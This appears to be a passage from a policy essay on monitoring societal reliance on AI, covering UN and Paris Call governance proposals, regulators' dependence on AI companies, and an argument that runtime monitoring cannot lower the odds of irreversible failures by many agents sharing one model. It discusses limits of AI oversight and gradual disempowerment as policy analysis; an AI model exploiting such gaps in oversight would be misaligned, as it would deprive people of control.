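At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that governments could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that AI companies must be accountable too (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Incident reports would do little to reveal a gradual rise in reliance on AI, because reliance can grow for years without causing an incident.

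The French president's office published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) on 9 November. It commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. It has no deadlines, and a French safety group complained that it lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

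| Arrangement | Does it cover slow reliance? | Can it demand data? | Can it compel action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only if a company or the Commission treats it as a systemic risk | Yes, from model providers | Yes |
| UN panel and dialogue | The panel could study it | No | No |
| UN framework that Guterres wants | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Paris Call | No, it concerns the risks of frontier models | No | No |

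A body without legal powers can still collect information when its members are worried. *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* (Noonan and Hertzberg, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the FSB was asking its members about the risks of a single model, Anthropic's Mythos. However, ten years of retirements do not attract the same attention as a new and powerful model.

Even authorities that care only about sudden dangers have a reason to measure reliance. The Commission can take a dangerous model off the market, and Stanciuc reports that the companies in Paris promised mechanisms for shutting models down. If thousands of clinics depend on a model, officials would hesitate to switch it off because doing so would harm patients. Governments faced the same choice in 2008 with banks too important to fail. Without fallback capacity, officials may be unable in practice to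 use their power to withdraw a model.

### Dependence on AI companies

An AI monitor could be in a worse position than the IMF was when it deferred to the American and British authorities, because the monitor might depend on the companies themselves rather than on the public officials who supervise them. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote in *The AI power paradox* that the companies alone understand most of what they are creating. Their later article concluded that regulators can oversee AI properly only by collaborating with the companies. Suleyman had an interest in that conclusion, but it is largely right about what new models can do.

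It is less true of reliance, because users have most of the relevant facts. A hospital knows how many radiologists it employs and can find out how many scans they read in a week without AI. AI companies don't have these figures. The monitor would need AI companies mainly to tell it which organisations depend on each model, including those that use it through other companies' software. Auditors could check much of this against contracts and invoices, so the monitor might need accountants and hospital managers more than machine-learning researchers.

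Mehta suggests that the authority employ its own specialists for the expertise it does need, make officials wait before joining an AI company, and disclose private meetings. His rule that uncertainty raises a score would help even more. The IMF did not know where American mortgage risk had gone, and under such a rule that ignorance would have made its assessment more pessimistic.

The monitor would probably depend on AI too, using it to read thousands of fallback plans. If it used the same model as the hospitals, it could overlook the same mistakes. It would need people to read a sample of the plans without AI, and it should take the same withdrawal tests it sets for others.

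### Governments that refuse to be reviewed

A government that counts on AI for growth may refuse a review that could lead to advice to keep more staff, as the United States declined an IMF assessment before 2008. In September 2026, President Trump and several AI executives reached an agreement that focuses mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In 2025, the American government redirected its AI safety institute towards standards and innovation, as Mehta notes.

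Others can partly work around a refusal. The EU can demand information from American companies that offer their models in Europe, though this would show Europe's dependence on them, not America's. National security may also give governments a reason to measure their dependence on foreign suppliers. At the Barbados summit, the host country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI "on its own terms", Xinhua reports. Governments would more readily accept a review that helps their country do this than one that appears to slow it down. This argument is weakest in the United States, where many of the main suppliers are domestic.

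Mehta thinks that agreement among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would achieve a lot, and that a voluntary pilot could provide a tested model for later laws. But he warns that a hostile government could inherit the system and use it to spy on companies or punish those it dislikes. Data on reliance would also be sensitive because a list of hospitals and power companies that cannot work without AI would be valuable to an attacker. Mehta proposes collecting as little data as possible, penalising any use for other purposes, and making the system expire unless lawmakers renew it. When monitoring reliance, sector regulators could also keep the details and pass on only totals and shared dependencies.

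### Can monitoring prevent an irreversible loss?

Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity, raise a more fundamental objection. They study large numbers of AI agents that run on the same model and can take actions such as making payments. A fault in that model affects all the agents at once, and adding more agents does not reduce the risk. Monitoring and intervention can control reversible harm. But they prove that no amount of monitoring while the agents are running changes the probability of an irreversible event that hits the whole system. Only measures taken in advance change it, such as removing the agents' ability to take the dangerous action.

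A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Suppose the event has a constant rate Λ (lambda) per year. The probability that it happens within T years is:

1 − e^(−ΛT)

An event with a 1% chance of occurring each year has about an 18% chance of occurring at least once in 20 years. If prevention halves the annual rate, that chance falls to about 9.5%. The formula doesn't include monitoring, so monitoring doesn't change the calculated probability.

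The result assumes that nobody can undo the harm once the action has happened, that reviewers cannot intercept the action beforehand, and that the timing of the event does not depend on what the people in control do while the system runs. Nagaraj and Lee call this last assumption "commit-exogeneity". The conclusion follows almost by definition from these assumptions, because a monitor that cannot stop, delay or reverse an event can hardly be useful. The assumptions are plausible for an agent that makes a huge irrevocable payment in less than a second.

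These assumptions fit a slow loss of fallback capacity badly. A hospital that lets its radiologists go over ten years can reverse the early steps by hiring and training replacements. An authority can see the decline and intervene before the last experienced radiologist leaves. The third assumption also fails, because the date on which the hospital can no longer recover depends on what the authority does.

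The formula's assumptions could become more realistic later. In Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, people lose the ability to respond as they lose influence. People may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it, and by then monitoring would be as useless as it is in the formula.

Nagaraj and Lee sensibly recommend limiting shared dependence on any single model before problems occur, but this requires a slower kind of monitoring. For example, a government cannot enforce a rule that no supplier may handle more than 40% of a country's urgent scans unless somebody counts the scans. Nagaraj and Lee also find that agents that defer to each other more under stress can fail together even if they run on different models, so such a limit would not remove every common exposure.

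Monitoring also has to be fast enough for somebody to act on it. In the earlier hospital example, fallback capacity fell by 10 points a year and the group had to act at 60%. Reports and decisions take time too:

warning level = action level + yearly fall × years of delay

If the figures arrive a year late and the government takes two years to agree on a rule, the warning has to come when capacity falls to 90%. A country already at 80% would get it too late, and Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion would be right in practice even though their assumptions do not hold. If the figures are three months old and an existing rule automatically stops further job cuts, a warning at 62.5% is early enough.
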